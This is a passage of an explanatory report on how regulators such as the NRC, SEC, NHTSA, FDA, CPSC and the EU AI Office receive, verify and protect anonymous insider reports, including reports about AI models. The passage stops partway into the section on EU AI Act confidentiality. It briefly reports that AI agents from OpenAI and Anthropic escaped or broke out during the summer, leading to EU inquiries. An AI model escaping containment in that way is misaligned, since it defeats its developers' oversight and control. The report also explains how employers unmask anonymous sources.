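| The employee who receives the report forwards it to a coordinator | 5 calendar days | Same |
| The review board meets | 30 calendar days, or as soon as possible for an overriding safety issue | Same |
| The NRC sends an acknowledgement restating the concerns | 30 calendar days | No letter |
| The NRC sends news of a delayed case | At least every 180 days | No letter, but the sender can call for news |
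| Staff finish evaluating a simple safety concern | A goal of six months | Same |
| The board looks again at a case that is still open | After six months, then about every four months | Same |
| The NRC explains its conclusions | When it has decided every concern | A memo goes into the file instead |

The NRC promises the same type of review whether or not the sender gives a name. But an anonymous sender doesn't get the acknowledgement letter, so they can't use it to check whether staff understood the report. People who receive a closing letter can also object to the conclusions. The board must then meet again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days.

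The NRC's Office of Enforcement, which had run the allegation programme, lost its independent status in a reorganisation that Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* (2026) dates to about July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reported that allegations staff would join the offices that oversee reactors and nuclear materials. The firm saw the change as part of a shift in resources towards licensing. It is too early to say whether the NRC will meet the deadlines under the new arrangement.

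### Asking the company or inspecting it

The NRC's policy is to refer a concern to the company whenever possible and appropriate, because the company is primarily responsible for safety and has the staff, equipment and records at hand. The NRC's letter describes the concern but leaves out the name of the person who raised it and anything else that could identify them. The NRC asks for a written report, including an explanation of how the company kept its reviewers independent. If the company interviews workers or examines samples, it must justify how many it chose.

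NRC staff should then verify part of the answer themselves. They can confirm that the procedures and calculations the company cites exist, compare its answer with recent inspections, ask follow-up questions or carry out their own inspection. If the company's review was not thorough, the NRC can ask for another or take over the work.

Unless there is an overriding safety issue, staff generally don't write to the company if the letter would expose the sender or help the company obstruct an investigation. They also avoid writing if the concern is about the senior managers who would handle the reply. Before writing, they normally tell the sender and listen to any objection. They can't do this if an anonymous sender has left no way to reach them, so they have to guess which details would identify that person.

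POGO, a watchdog group, argued in an older letter that the NRC should investigate most allegations itself. It pointed out that the NRC, unlike a company, can issue subpoenas and question people under oath, and that investigating directly would largely avoid the risk of exposing the sender. It also described a widespread feeling among plant guards that the NRC was "in the pocket of the licensee". The argument is strongest for claims of concealment, because a company accused of hiding a test result is a poor judge of whether it did. For a technical problem such as a faulty valve, the company's own engineers may be the quickest to find it.

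A regulator can check a report by interviewing other workers, as the NRC did at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, where workers' reports rose fivefold in 2024. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, who felt free to raise concerns. Those interviews alone would not have revealed the problem in the operations department, where a specialist then led interviews with about 75 people. Most operators there would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers, and the team blamed senior management's behaviour. Because the NRC substantiated the claim with evidence from dozens of people, it no longer mattered who had made it.

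Reports about Saint Lucie from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Conditions may have improved, or workers may have given up on reporting. A follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new problems, which favours the first explanation.

### How many reports the NRC substantiates

In 2024 the NRC received 261 allegations, down from 268 in 2023. An allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns. The agency substantiated 18% of concerns about reactors and 39% of concerns about other users of nuclear materials, compared with five-year averages of about 22% and 47%. The NRC calculated the 2024 rates while some cases were still open, so the rates could change.

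The other concerns may still have been true. The NRC also closes a concern without substantiating it if there is too little information to reach a conclusion, or if the facts were right but did not amount to a safety problem or a violation. The rates also don't measure the reliability of insiders alone, because companies reported 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless violations, often after starting their own investigations.

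Neither the NRC nor the SEC publishes separate substantiation rates for anonymous and named reports. The NRC says anonymous reports are among the least common it receives, so a rate for a single year would be based on few cases. At Saint Lucie, 4% of workers' reports in 2024 were anonymous.

Anonymous reports might be confirmed less often than named ones even if their senders were equally honest. Investigators can't always ask an unnamed sender what they meant, so more of these reports would fail for lack of information. People may also be more likely to withhold their names when they accuse someone powerful, and those accusations may be harder to prove. A fair comparison would match reports by subject and level of detail, and count "not enough information" separately from "untrue". Figures from companies' own hotlines would be poorly suited to this comparison, because hotlines receive many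 personnel complaints that a safety regulator would never handle.

The NRC promises to review anonymous and named reports equally, but officials may still believe anonymous ones less readily. Two officials could follow the same steps and still differ in how thoroughly they investigate. A researcher could test whether naming the reporter affects credibility by giving officials identical reports with and without a name and comparing their credibility ratings.

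### Sorting tens of thousands of tips

The NRC receives about five allegations a week, few enough for a board to discuss each one. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If it convened a board for each tip, it would need more than 100 meetings every working day. Including other complaints and referrals, the total was a record 53,753, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

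Few of the tips, complaints and referrals the SEC receives can have led to a case of their own. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) puts the year's enforcement actions at 456 and the matters closed without action at 1,095. Together they equal less than 3% of the number received. This gives an idea of how much the SEC has to set aside, but it is not a success rate, because cases can take years and several tips may concern the same fraud.

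The three people who receive reports at the EU AI Office could probably handle as many as the NRC receives, which would be 87 each per year. If they received as many as the SEC's whistleblower programme, each would have 9,000 a year. They would then have to sort reports largely by first impressions, and could easily pass over a short, clumsy report of a grave danger in favour of a polished one about something minor.

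### Records that could confirm a claim about AI

To check a claim about an AI model, a regulator would mostly look for records, whereas a nuclear inspector can look at equipment such as a pump. The regulator would need to know which records the company is likely to keep. The following table gives examples.

| Claim | What could confirm it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed a safety test before release | A test log showing the date, model version, questions and scores | Whether the managers who approved the release knew |
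| The company tested a different version from the one it released | Identifiers for the tested and released versions | Whether the differences affected safety |
| Monitoring did not work for three weeks | A gap in the monitoring records, and messages about the repair | What users did with the model during the gap |
| The company hid an incident | An internal incident record with no matching report to the regulator | Whether the omission was deliberate |

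It makes sense to start with the checks that reveal least to the company. The regulator can use a secure inbox to ask the sender follow-up questions, such as who else would have seen the result, and compare the answers with documents the company has already filed. If the company reported one run of an evaluation and the sender describes two, the regulator has found a discrepancy without alerting the company.

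The next step is to demand documents from the company, and the wording of the demand can help expose the source. If the regulator asks for the log of one test on 3 March, the company will know that someone has talked about that test. A request for every safety evaluation from January to June would produce the same log along with many others, and point less clearly to the person who sent the report. But the company would take longer to answer it, and the regulator would have more to read.

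A regulator could test the model, but the result might be inconclusive. If the model gives dangerous answers, the danger is real whoever reported it. If it doesn't, the company may have fixed the fault since the report, or the test may have missed it, because models can respond differently to the same question. A new test also can't show what the company knew at the time. To find that out, the regulator needs the original records and, ideally, access to the old version of the model.

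### What the AI Office can demand and test

The AI Office has been able to use formal powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The Commission can fine a provider for sending incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The office can use an insider's report to judge whether a provider's answer leaves something out.

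Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives the two permitted grounds. The office can evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" suggest that other evidence could also justify an evaluation, and an anonymous report might be enough if it were detailed and serious.

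To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software send it questions) or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. With this access, the experts could repeat a test that an insider said the model had failed.

The office sent its first formal requests less than a month after it gained these powers. According to Mondaq, one of the two sets asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, although Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some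 of the most advanced models. When a regulator sends a broad set of questions to several companies at once, none of them can easily tell whether an insider prompted it.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so the case reveals little about how the office would treat an anonymous report of an incident they had not disclosed.

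The same case has raised a question about the office's powers, because some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, a report about dangerous behaviour that never left the laboratory might fail the first step of triage, however well the insider documented it.

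### How much a report should change the estimate

Bayes' rule is a way of working out how far new evidence should change an estimate. It starts with the odds before the evidence arrived and multiplies them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the defect is real ÷ chance of this evidence if it isn't)

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 AI products, 50 have a certain serious defect. Before any report arrives, the chance that a given product has the defect is 5%, or odds of 50 to 950.

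Suppose that 50 of 1,000 products are defective. Because most insiders stay silent, the regulator receives detailed anonymous reports about only 10 of the defective products (20%). It also receives equally detailed reports about 19 of the 950 sound products (2%), from people who are mistaken or malicious. The chance that a reported product is defective is therefore 10 in 29, or about 34%. This is nearly seven times the 5% chance before the report, but the report is still more likely to be wrong than right.

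The regulator now checks one detail, the date the report gives for a safety test, and the company's calendar confirms it. Suppose the date is correct in 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones, since a mistaken or resentful employee could also know when the test took place. The estimated probability that the report is true then rises only to about 44%.

Suppose the regulator instead obtains the test log. The log might show the failure the insider described for 80% of the true reports but only 10% of the false ones, where the cause could be faulty testing equipment. Then 8 of the 10 true reports and about 2 of the 19 false ones would pass this check, so the estimate for a report that passes rises to about 81%. If the log shows no failure, the estimate drops to about 10%, which is still twice the original 5%, because the log could be incomplete.

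A regulator learns the most by confirming details that would probably be wrong if the accusation were wrong. Confirming a detail that anyone in the building could know shows little more than that the sender had access. The regulator also doesn't need a high probability that the accusation is true before acting. A 34% chance of a serious defect is a good reason to demand a log, but not to order a recall.

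### False and malicious reports

The result depends heavily on how many detailed reports are false, and there is no good figure for that. A false report may come from an honest mistake, a misread technical result or a deliberate lie. NRC staff record whether they substantiated a concern, not whether the sender was sincere. Even if they find nothing, they may be unable to say the claim was untrue. For example, an anonymous letter to Massachusetts officials claimed that a worker at the closed Pilgrim nuclear plant had been exposed to unusually high radiation. The state forwarded it to the NRC, which told the Plymouth Independent that it had no evidence of overexposure.

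The SEC's figures are a better measure of nuisance reports than of malicious ones. Two people sent about 12,000 of its tips in fiscal 2025, or 44% of the total, and more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC did not say that these tips were false. It barred five people from its whistleblower programme in fiscal 2025 for repeatedly making frivolous claims for reward money, not for false tips. Two persistent senders can nearly double a regulator's apparent workload, so the number of tips is a poor guide to how many people have something to report.

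Anonymity removes one deterrent to lying, since a regulator can't easily punish someone it can't identify, but it also removes some of the reward for a person who wants credit or money. A grudge is weak evidence of whether a report is true, because an employee who was badly treated after raising a danger may be both resentful and right. If the regulator keeps the report private and looks for corroboration before it acts, a false accusation takes up staff time and some of the company's time but need not harm the company's reputation.

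Detail may become less convincing as AI improves, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to write a plausible technical account of a failed safety test. If this doubled the share of sound products that attracted a detailed false report, from 2% to 4%, the example's estimate after the first report would fall from 34% to 21%. A log confirming the failure would still raise that estimate to 68%.

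## How the reporter's identity is protected, and how it comes out

A regulator that learns an insider's name usually has a legal duty to keep it secret, with exceptions mostly for court cases. But the company can still work out the name itself, which is probably the greater danger for someone who reports anonymously.

### The duty of secrecy

The main European rule is Article 16 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), better known as the Whistleblower Directive. Only the staff authorised to receive or follow up a report may know who sent it, unless the sender explicitly agrees to wider disclosure. The same rule covers any other information that could reveal the sender's identity, "directly or indirectly". For example, an official would break it by telling a company with a three-person biosecurity team that "someone on your biosecurity team" had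 sent a report.

If a report reaches an official who isn't responsible for handling it, that official must not reveal who sent it and must forward it unaltered to the right staff. Authorities can skip the usual acknowledgement if they reasonably believe it would risk revealing the sender's identity, for example because they have only a work address. Member states must penalise anyone who breaches the duty to keep the sender's identity confidential.

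SEC Rule 21F-7, which FindLaw reproduces, bars the agency from disclosing information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This protection covers only people who used the SEC's whistleblower procedure. The form asks whether the sender is filing under the whistleblower programme. The SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections* tells people to answer "yes" if they want the extra confidentiality, even if they have no interest in an award. An insider who answers "no" because they don't want money could accidentally lose that protection.

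The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, guarantees secrecy to fewer people. Under its December 2024 rule, the guarantee covers only employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report something likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. NHTSA intends to protect other insiders too, but the statute doesn't require it to. Commenters objected that people would stay silent if they couldn't predict how the agency would rate the danger. NHTSA replied that Congress had written the limit into the law. The limit matters more at NHTSA than it would at the SEC, because NHTSA generally publishes the material from its defect investigations, while the SEC keeps its investigative material confidential.

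| | EU directive | SEC | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the guarantee | People who learned of a breach through work | People who use the whistleblower procedure | Industry employees and contractors who report a serious danger |
| Exceptions for courts and accused people | Where EU or national law requires disclosure and it is necessary and proportionate | Where the SEC must disclose the information to a defendant or respondent | Include grand juries, and witnesses and defendants in criminal investigations |
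| Sharing with other authorities | Secure transfer to the competent authority; the reporter is told | US authorities, which must keep the secret; foreign ones on terms the SEC chooses | Federal agencies, which must keep the secret |
| Warning before disclosure | Yes, with written reasons, unless it would jeopardise the case | None in the rule | None in the rule |

### When a regulator may reveal a name

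The exception for accused people exists because secrecy can make a trial unfair. Suppose a regulator wants to fine an executive for hiding a failed safety test, and its main evidence is an insider's statement. The executive can't properly challenge the statement without knowing who made it and whether that person was present. The European Union's directive therefore gives accused people the right to be heard and to see their file. It also requires authorities to protect the identity of the accused during the investigation.

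A regulator can often avoid the conflict by building its case on other evidence. If the test log proves the failure, the insider doesn't have to testify, and their name may never matter. If the report was anonymous, the regulator has no name to reveal, but the documents in its file may still point to one person.

Under NHTSA's rule, the ban on disclosure can lapse for information that the agency also receives from another source, such as an inspection, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 513.5*. An insider who sends in a memo can't count on its contents staying secret if inspectors later collect the same memo from the company.

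At NHTSA, too, an anonymous insider has to report through a lawyer, who must check the client's government identification and keep a signed original of the form. The client must consent in advance to the lawyer giving NHTSA that form if the agency asks for it, which would reveal the client's identity.

### How a report can identify its sender

Companies can often identify a sender without the regulator's help. A downloaded document may carry a watermark, a print date or the user name of the person who saved it. A company can also give each recipient a slightly different version of a sensitive memo, so that a quotation reveals whose copy it came from. Retyping the text removes the watermark but preserves any wording unique to that copy, and it makes the document harder for the regulator to authenticate.

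The National Law Review's *Anonymous Whistleblowing to the SEC* advises insiders and their lawyers to weigh each document's value against the risk of exposure and, if they send a risky one, to mark it on the SEC's form and explain how it could reveal the insider's identity. NHTSA's form has a similar question. Investigators can tell from the answers which pages not to show the company.

Writing style is harder to disguise. People have habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing, and an employer may have thousands of messages from each employee to compare with a report. Language models make that comparison quick, and OpenAI's security team has reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to look for the source of a leak. An insider could ask a chatbot to rewrite the report, preferably one whose logs the employer can't read.

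Timing can reveal who sent a report even if the company never sees it. If managers overrule an engineer about a test on Friday and an inspector asks about that test on Tuesday, the managers will probably suspect the engineer. The regulator could wait a month or include its questions in a routine inspection, but it may not be able to if the danger is urgent.

The contents of the report are a further clue, because the details that help an investigator most are often ones that few people knew.

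### From 2,000 people to four

The numbers in this example are invented. A company with 2,000 staff obtains an anonymous report about a biology evaluation that failed on 3 March. Its security team compares each detail with the company's records.

| Detail in the report | Who fits it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The sender works at the company | All staff | 2,000 |
| A slide from a restricted folder | Staff who opened the folder | 140 |
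| An account of a meeting on 5 March | Those who attended or received the notes | 24 |
| The score of the first test run, which was not in the notes | Those who opened the results file | 9 |
| The remark that the previous model passed "when we ran it" | Those who had worked on the earlier evaluation | 4 |

No detail in the table would identify anyone by itself, but together they shrink the group quickly because each one narrows the group left by the others. If every detail cut the group in half, 11 would be enough to single out one person in 2,000, since 2^11 is 2,048. The slide alone narrows the group almost as much as four such details would.

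The insider could have omitted the score and the remark about the previous model, which would have left 24 possible sources. The regulator would have lost little, because the test log would contain the score anyway and the regulator could still have asked about the date and the meeting.

Managers are unlikely to suspect all four people equally. If one of the four argued against the release on 5 March, they will suspect that person first. They may be wrong. Someone who opened the results file could have mentioned the score to a colleague, and if that colleague wrote the report, none of the four did.

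### The Barclays letters

The best-documented attempt to unmask an anonymous writer comes from banking. In June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone claiming to be a long-term institutional shareholder. The letter criticised the bank for hiring a former colleague of its chief executive, Jes Staley, and questioned how Staley had handled personal issues involving that colleague at a previous employer. Three days later a similar letter, supposedly from a group of Barclays employees, reached the bank's New York office.

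Staley thought the first letter was malicious, though he believed some of its older allegations were true. On 28 June he asked the bank's security team to find the author, according to the *Final Notice* (2018) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks. The next day, senior colleagues advised him not to, and he dropped the matter. On 8 July the compliance department told him the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the author in such a case. He took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as a whistleblower's report. On 11 July he told the security team he had clearance to go ahead.

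The team sent the envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the sender had bought the postage and what it cost. The team tried but failed to get video of the purchase, and never identified the author. The lead came from the envelope, so more careful wording in the letter would not have prevented it. For an online report, the equivalent of the envelope is the record of the connection, which New York's portal used Tor to hide.

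Barclays' board learned of the search in early 2017 and notified the regulators. In May 2018 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Staley a combined £642,430, as the FCA announced. That was about 14% of his annual pay, which the PRA put at £4.59 million. The regulators also required Barclays to report to them every year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The Bank of England described the measures as the first of their kind. New York's financial regulator fined the bank itself $15 million in December 2018, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

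The letters went to the bank, not to a regulator, and Staley's search did not identify who sent them. The British regulators could still punish him because a bank's chief executive has a personal duty to act with "due skill, care and diligence". Executives at AI developers do not appear to have a comparable duty. Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive expressly forbids a company to look for a sender. The directive does require member states to penalise attempts to hinder reporting, and a search like Staley's might count as one.

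### Proving retaliation after an anonymous report

Someone who claims retaliation for a report must usually show that the employer knew or suspected they made it. Suppose the company in the example dismisses one of the four suspects six months later, in a round of redundancies. No email links the dismissal to the report, and the managers testify that they never found out who wrote it. Every precaution the insider took to stay anonymous makes that testimony more believable.

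The link between an objection and a dismissal is hard to prove, even if the employer knows who objected. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell which account is right, and a court might struggle to as well.

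Making a claim also ends the insider's anonymity. According to NHTSA, if an employee in the US car industry complains to the Department of Labor about retaliation, the department must notify the employer in writing of the complaint and the substance of the evidence. The employee must also be able to prove that they wrote the report. The code to a secure inbox or a copy left with a lawyer could serve as proof, so either is worth keeping, though not on a work computer.

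### Protection under the EU directive

The European Union's directive deals with this problem more directly than the American laws. Under Article 6(3), people who reported anonymously still qualify for protection if they are later identified and suffer retaliation. In court, they have to establish only that they made the report and suffered some harm at work. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

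The insider therefore doesn't have to begin by proving what the employer knew. Ignorance of the report should still be a defence, because the directive defines retaliation as "prompted by" a report, but the employer would have to produce the evidence. A company could probably do so if it selected people for redundancy by a formula fixed before the report arrived, but would find it harder if it selected them in an undocumented conversation.

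The directive forbids retaliation ranging from dismissal and blacklisting to ostracism and psychiatric referrals. A confidentiality agreement can't override the protection, even if the report contains trade secrets, as long as the insider reasonably believed that disclosing them was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive gives no immunity to someone who committed a separate crime to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account. Anyone who knowingly reports something false faces penalties.

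Colleagues and relatives connected with the reporter are also protected. It is less clear whether that protection covers someone the company wrongly suspects of reporting. The presumption of retaliation applies only if the claimant proves they made a report, and this person didn't make one. They might qualify as a connected colleague, but a court would have to decide.

Since 2 August 2026 this protection has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Before then, Pingen explains, an insider could rely on the directive only if the case also involved a subject it already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. People who report to the AI Office qualify on the same terms as those who report to a national authority. There appears to be no public court ruling yet on retaliation over an AI Act report.

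It is uncertain whether the directive protects people employed outside the EU. They can send reports to the AI Office, and the directive's definition of a reporting person does not mention where the person works. But member states' laws and courts provide the remedies. An engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses her would have to persuade a court that one of those laws governs her employment, and she seems unlikely to succeed if her contract is Californian and has no European connection.

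SB 53 might not protect her either. It protects reports of catastrophic risk made to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, according to LawAI, and the AI Office is none of these. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but it is unclear whether that includes a foreign agency. She would be safer if she also reported to an American authority.

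### Remedies in California

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. These rules are less useful to an employee who reported anonymously than to one whose manager knew about the report, because a report the manager didn't know about can't have contributed to the decision.

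The general statute is better on this point because it also forbids employers from retaliating against employees they believe have reported. This could protect a wrongly suspected colleague, who has no obvious claim under the EU's presumption.

Courts in California can order an employer to stop the retaliation while a case continues, and can award damages. The state's own penalty is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, but the employee has to be willing to bring one.

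LawAI also found that people can use the anonymous internal channel with only a good-faith belief, but need "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reported an honest suspicion with little evidence could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them. The law also does not protect family members, although LawAI notes that both spouses often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. An insider might accept the risk to their own job but stay silent to protect their partner's.

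### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give current and former employees and independent contractors across the United States a legal claim if they faced retaliation for reporting. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let others steal the technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Insiders could report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true.

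As in California, the insider would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. A successful claimant could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Claimants would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three from discovering the key facts if that is later, with a limit of ten. The longer period could help anonymous reporters, who may learn only years later that the company had identified them. Employers couldn't use arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court. The bill offers no rewards for reporting.

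The bill's danger standard is much lower than SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and Sayidali and colleagues call it the bill's defining feature. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an insider would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the insider had no protection. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to take years to settle what it means. They support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase.

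Gitau and colleagues list other gaps:

- It covers violations of federal law but not of state laws such as SB 53.
- It leaves out employees of independent evaluation organisations that test a developer's models without working for the developer.
- It does not explicitly mention equity, which can be worth more than an AI employee's salary.
- It does not protect an employee's visa.
- It stops a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement after a protected report, but not from using one to discourage the report beforehand.

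The bill also has no fine for retaliation. The critics suggest a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion.

One proposal relevant to anonymous reporting is to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. That would help people whose managers know about the report at once. It might do little for someone who reports anonymously to a regulator, because the regulator could take three months to decide what to do, and the 90 days could run out before it first questioned the company. Counting from the day the company learned of the report, or began looking for its author, would suit these cases better, although the reporter would need evidence of that date.

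In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

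### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

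The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

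METR is not a regulator, and the dispute is not known to involve a report to one. If the dispute reached a court, this could matter a great deal, because SB 53 and the proposed federal act protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and an outside evaluator is neither. Researchers who tell an evaluator about a problem may therefore have less protection than if they had sent the same information to the Attorney General, even if dealing with the evaluator is part of their work.

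## What regulators may not tell the public

An insider's report can lead a regulator to a defect months before the public hears about it. Officials may stay silent to protect the insider, the investigation, or confidential business information.

| What the silence protects | Who benefits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter's identity | The reporter, and people deciding whether to report in future | Normally never |
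| The investigation | The regulator and the people it is trying to keep safe; also the accused, who might otherwise not get a fair hearing | When the case closes, including any appeals |
| Confidential business information | The company and its investors | When the information becomes public or stops being valuable, which may be never |

A single report can contain information that a regulator must withhold for different reasons. Suppose an engineer sends a regulator her account of a meeting, the log of a failed test and some source code. The account could identify her, the log is evidence in an open case, and the code is a trade secret. Once the case closes, the regulator might be able to release the log but would still have to withhold the account and the code.

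### The FDA's rules

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. Under FDA regulations, the agency withholds a record only if it expects release to harm an interest that one of the Act's exemptions protects, or if another law prohibits release.

Two laws protect companies' secrets. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets they learn at work, unless another law authorises it. Penalties include up to a year in prison and loss of the job. Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA's governing statute, is narrower. It forbids anyone to reveal a secret "method or process" that the agency learned of through particular powers, such as inspecting a factory. Officials may share the secret within their department, with courts hearing cases under the statute, and with Congress.

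An engineer who writes to the FDA about how her employer's algorithm works has volunteered the information, so section 301(j) may not cover it. The Trade Secrets Act probably does, because it applies to whatever officials learn in the course of their work.

The exemptions that matter most for insiders' reports cover business secrets, personal privacy and law enforcement records. Under the rules in the eCFR, the FDA's commissioner can release investigation records early if that would serve the public interest, but will do so "only very rarely" while a criminal prosecution is possible. The commissioner cannot release trade secrets or confidential commercial information on public-interest grounds.

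The result of a failed safety test is probably not a trade secret under the FDA's definition, which requires a direct relationship to the process of making the product. But the company could claim it is confidential commercial information, meaning valuable data of a kind that businesses customarily keep in strict confidence. The FDA could avoid much of that dispute by publishing its own conclusion that the product is unsafe and leaving out the company's data.

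Companies also have 10 working days to object, with reasons, before the FDA releases records they have marked as confidential. If the FDA disagrees, it must wait another five working days, during which the company can ask a court to block the release.

The secrecy of an investigation ends when the FDA makes a final decision not to act, or when any action it took is over, including court appeals. The agency must then release the records on request unless another exemption applies. Statements that witnesses gave under a promise of confidentiality stay secret even then.

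The FDA must give a congressional committee or subcommittee any record that its chair requests for committee business, including records the agency cannot release to the public. A member of Congress acting alone has no more right to these records than anyone else. An insider who thinks the FDA is ignoring a report could therefore ask a committee chair to request the file.

### Notice to the manufacturer before publication

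The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates ordinary household goods, which would include a toy with a built-in chatbot. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Public disclosure of information*, makes it unusually hard for the CPSC to name a company publicly.

Before the CPSC publishes a statement that would let the public readily identify a product's manufacturer, it must normally send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days ahead and give it a reasonable chance to comment. The commission must also take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act. If the manufacturer disputes a document's accuracy and the CPSC still decides to publish it, the commission must give the manufacturer at least five days' notice. The manufacturer can then ask a court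 to stop the release. The court has to rule within 30 days only if the CPSC asks for an expedited hearing on safety grounds.

Suppose an insider reports that a toy's chatbot tells children how to start fires. The CPSC sends the manufacturer its summary on 1 March, the manufacturer disputes it on 16 March, and the CPSC gives five days' notice of publication the same day. The CPSC could publish on 21 March at the earliest. If the manufacturer sued and the CPSC asked for an expedited hearing on 21 March, the ruling might not come until 20 April.

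The CPSC can shorten the notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. It can also skip the notice if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule, or if it has gone to court over an imminent hazard. A safety rule is unlikely to cover what a toy says, so the CPSC would probably have to rely on one of the other exceptions.

If the manufacturer reports the danger, as the Act sometimes requires, the CPSC generally can't publish that report until it has issued a formal complaint or accepted a settlement. It can publish sooner if the company agrees or the commission finds that public safety requires it. The same limits apply to sharing the report with an insider or a journalist.

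The consumer group Public Citizen calls the notice process "laborious and time-consuming", and its *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) argues that the process holds back critical safety information. In 2008, Congress had already shortened the normal notice period from 30 days to 15. The Act also requires the CPSC to retract inaccurate or misleading statements as prominently as it made them, which gives a wrongly accused company some remedy without delaying accurate warnings.

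The CPSC also runs a public database of reports of harm. Under *15 USC 2055a*, it includes reports from consumers, government agencies, health care professionals, child service providers and public safety bodies. Manufacturers' employees are not on the list, so the database could include a parent's report that a toy frightened a child but might not include an engineer's report about the cause.

### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

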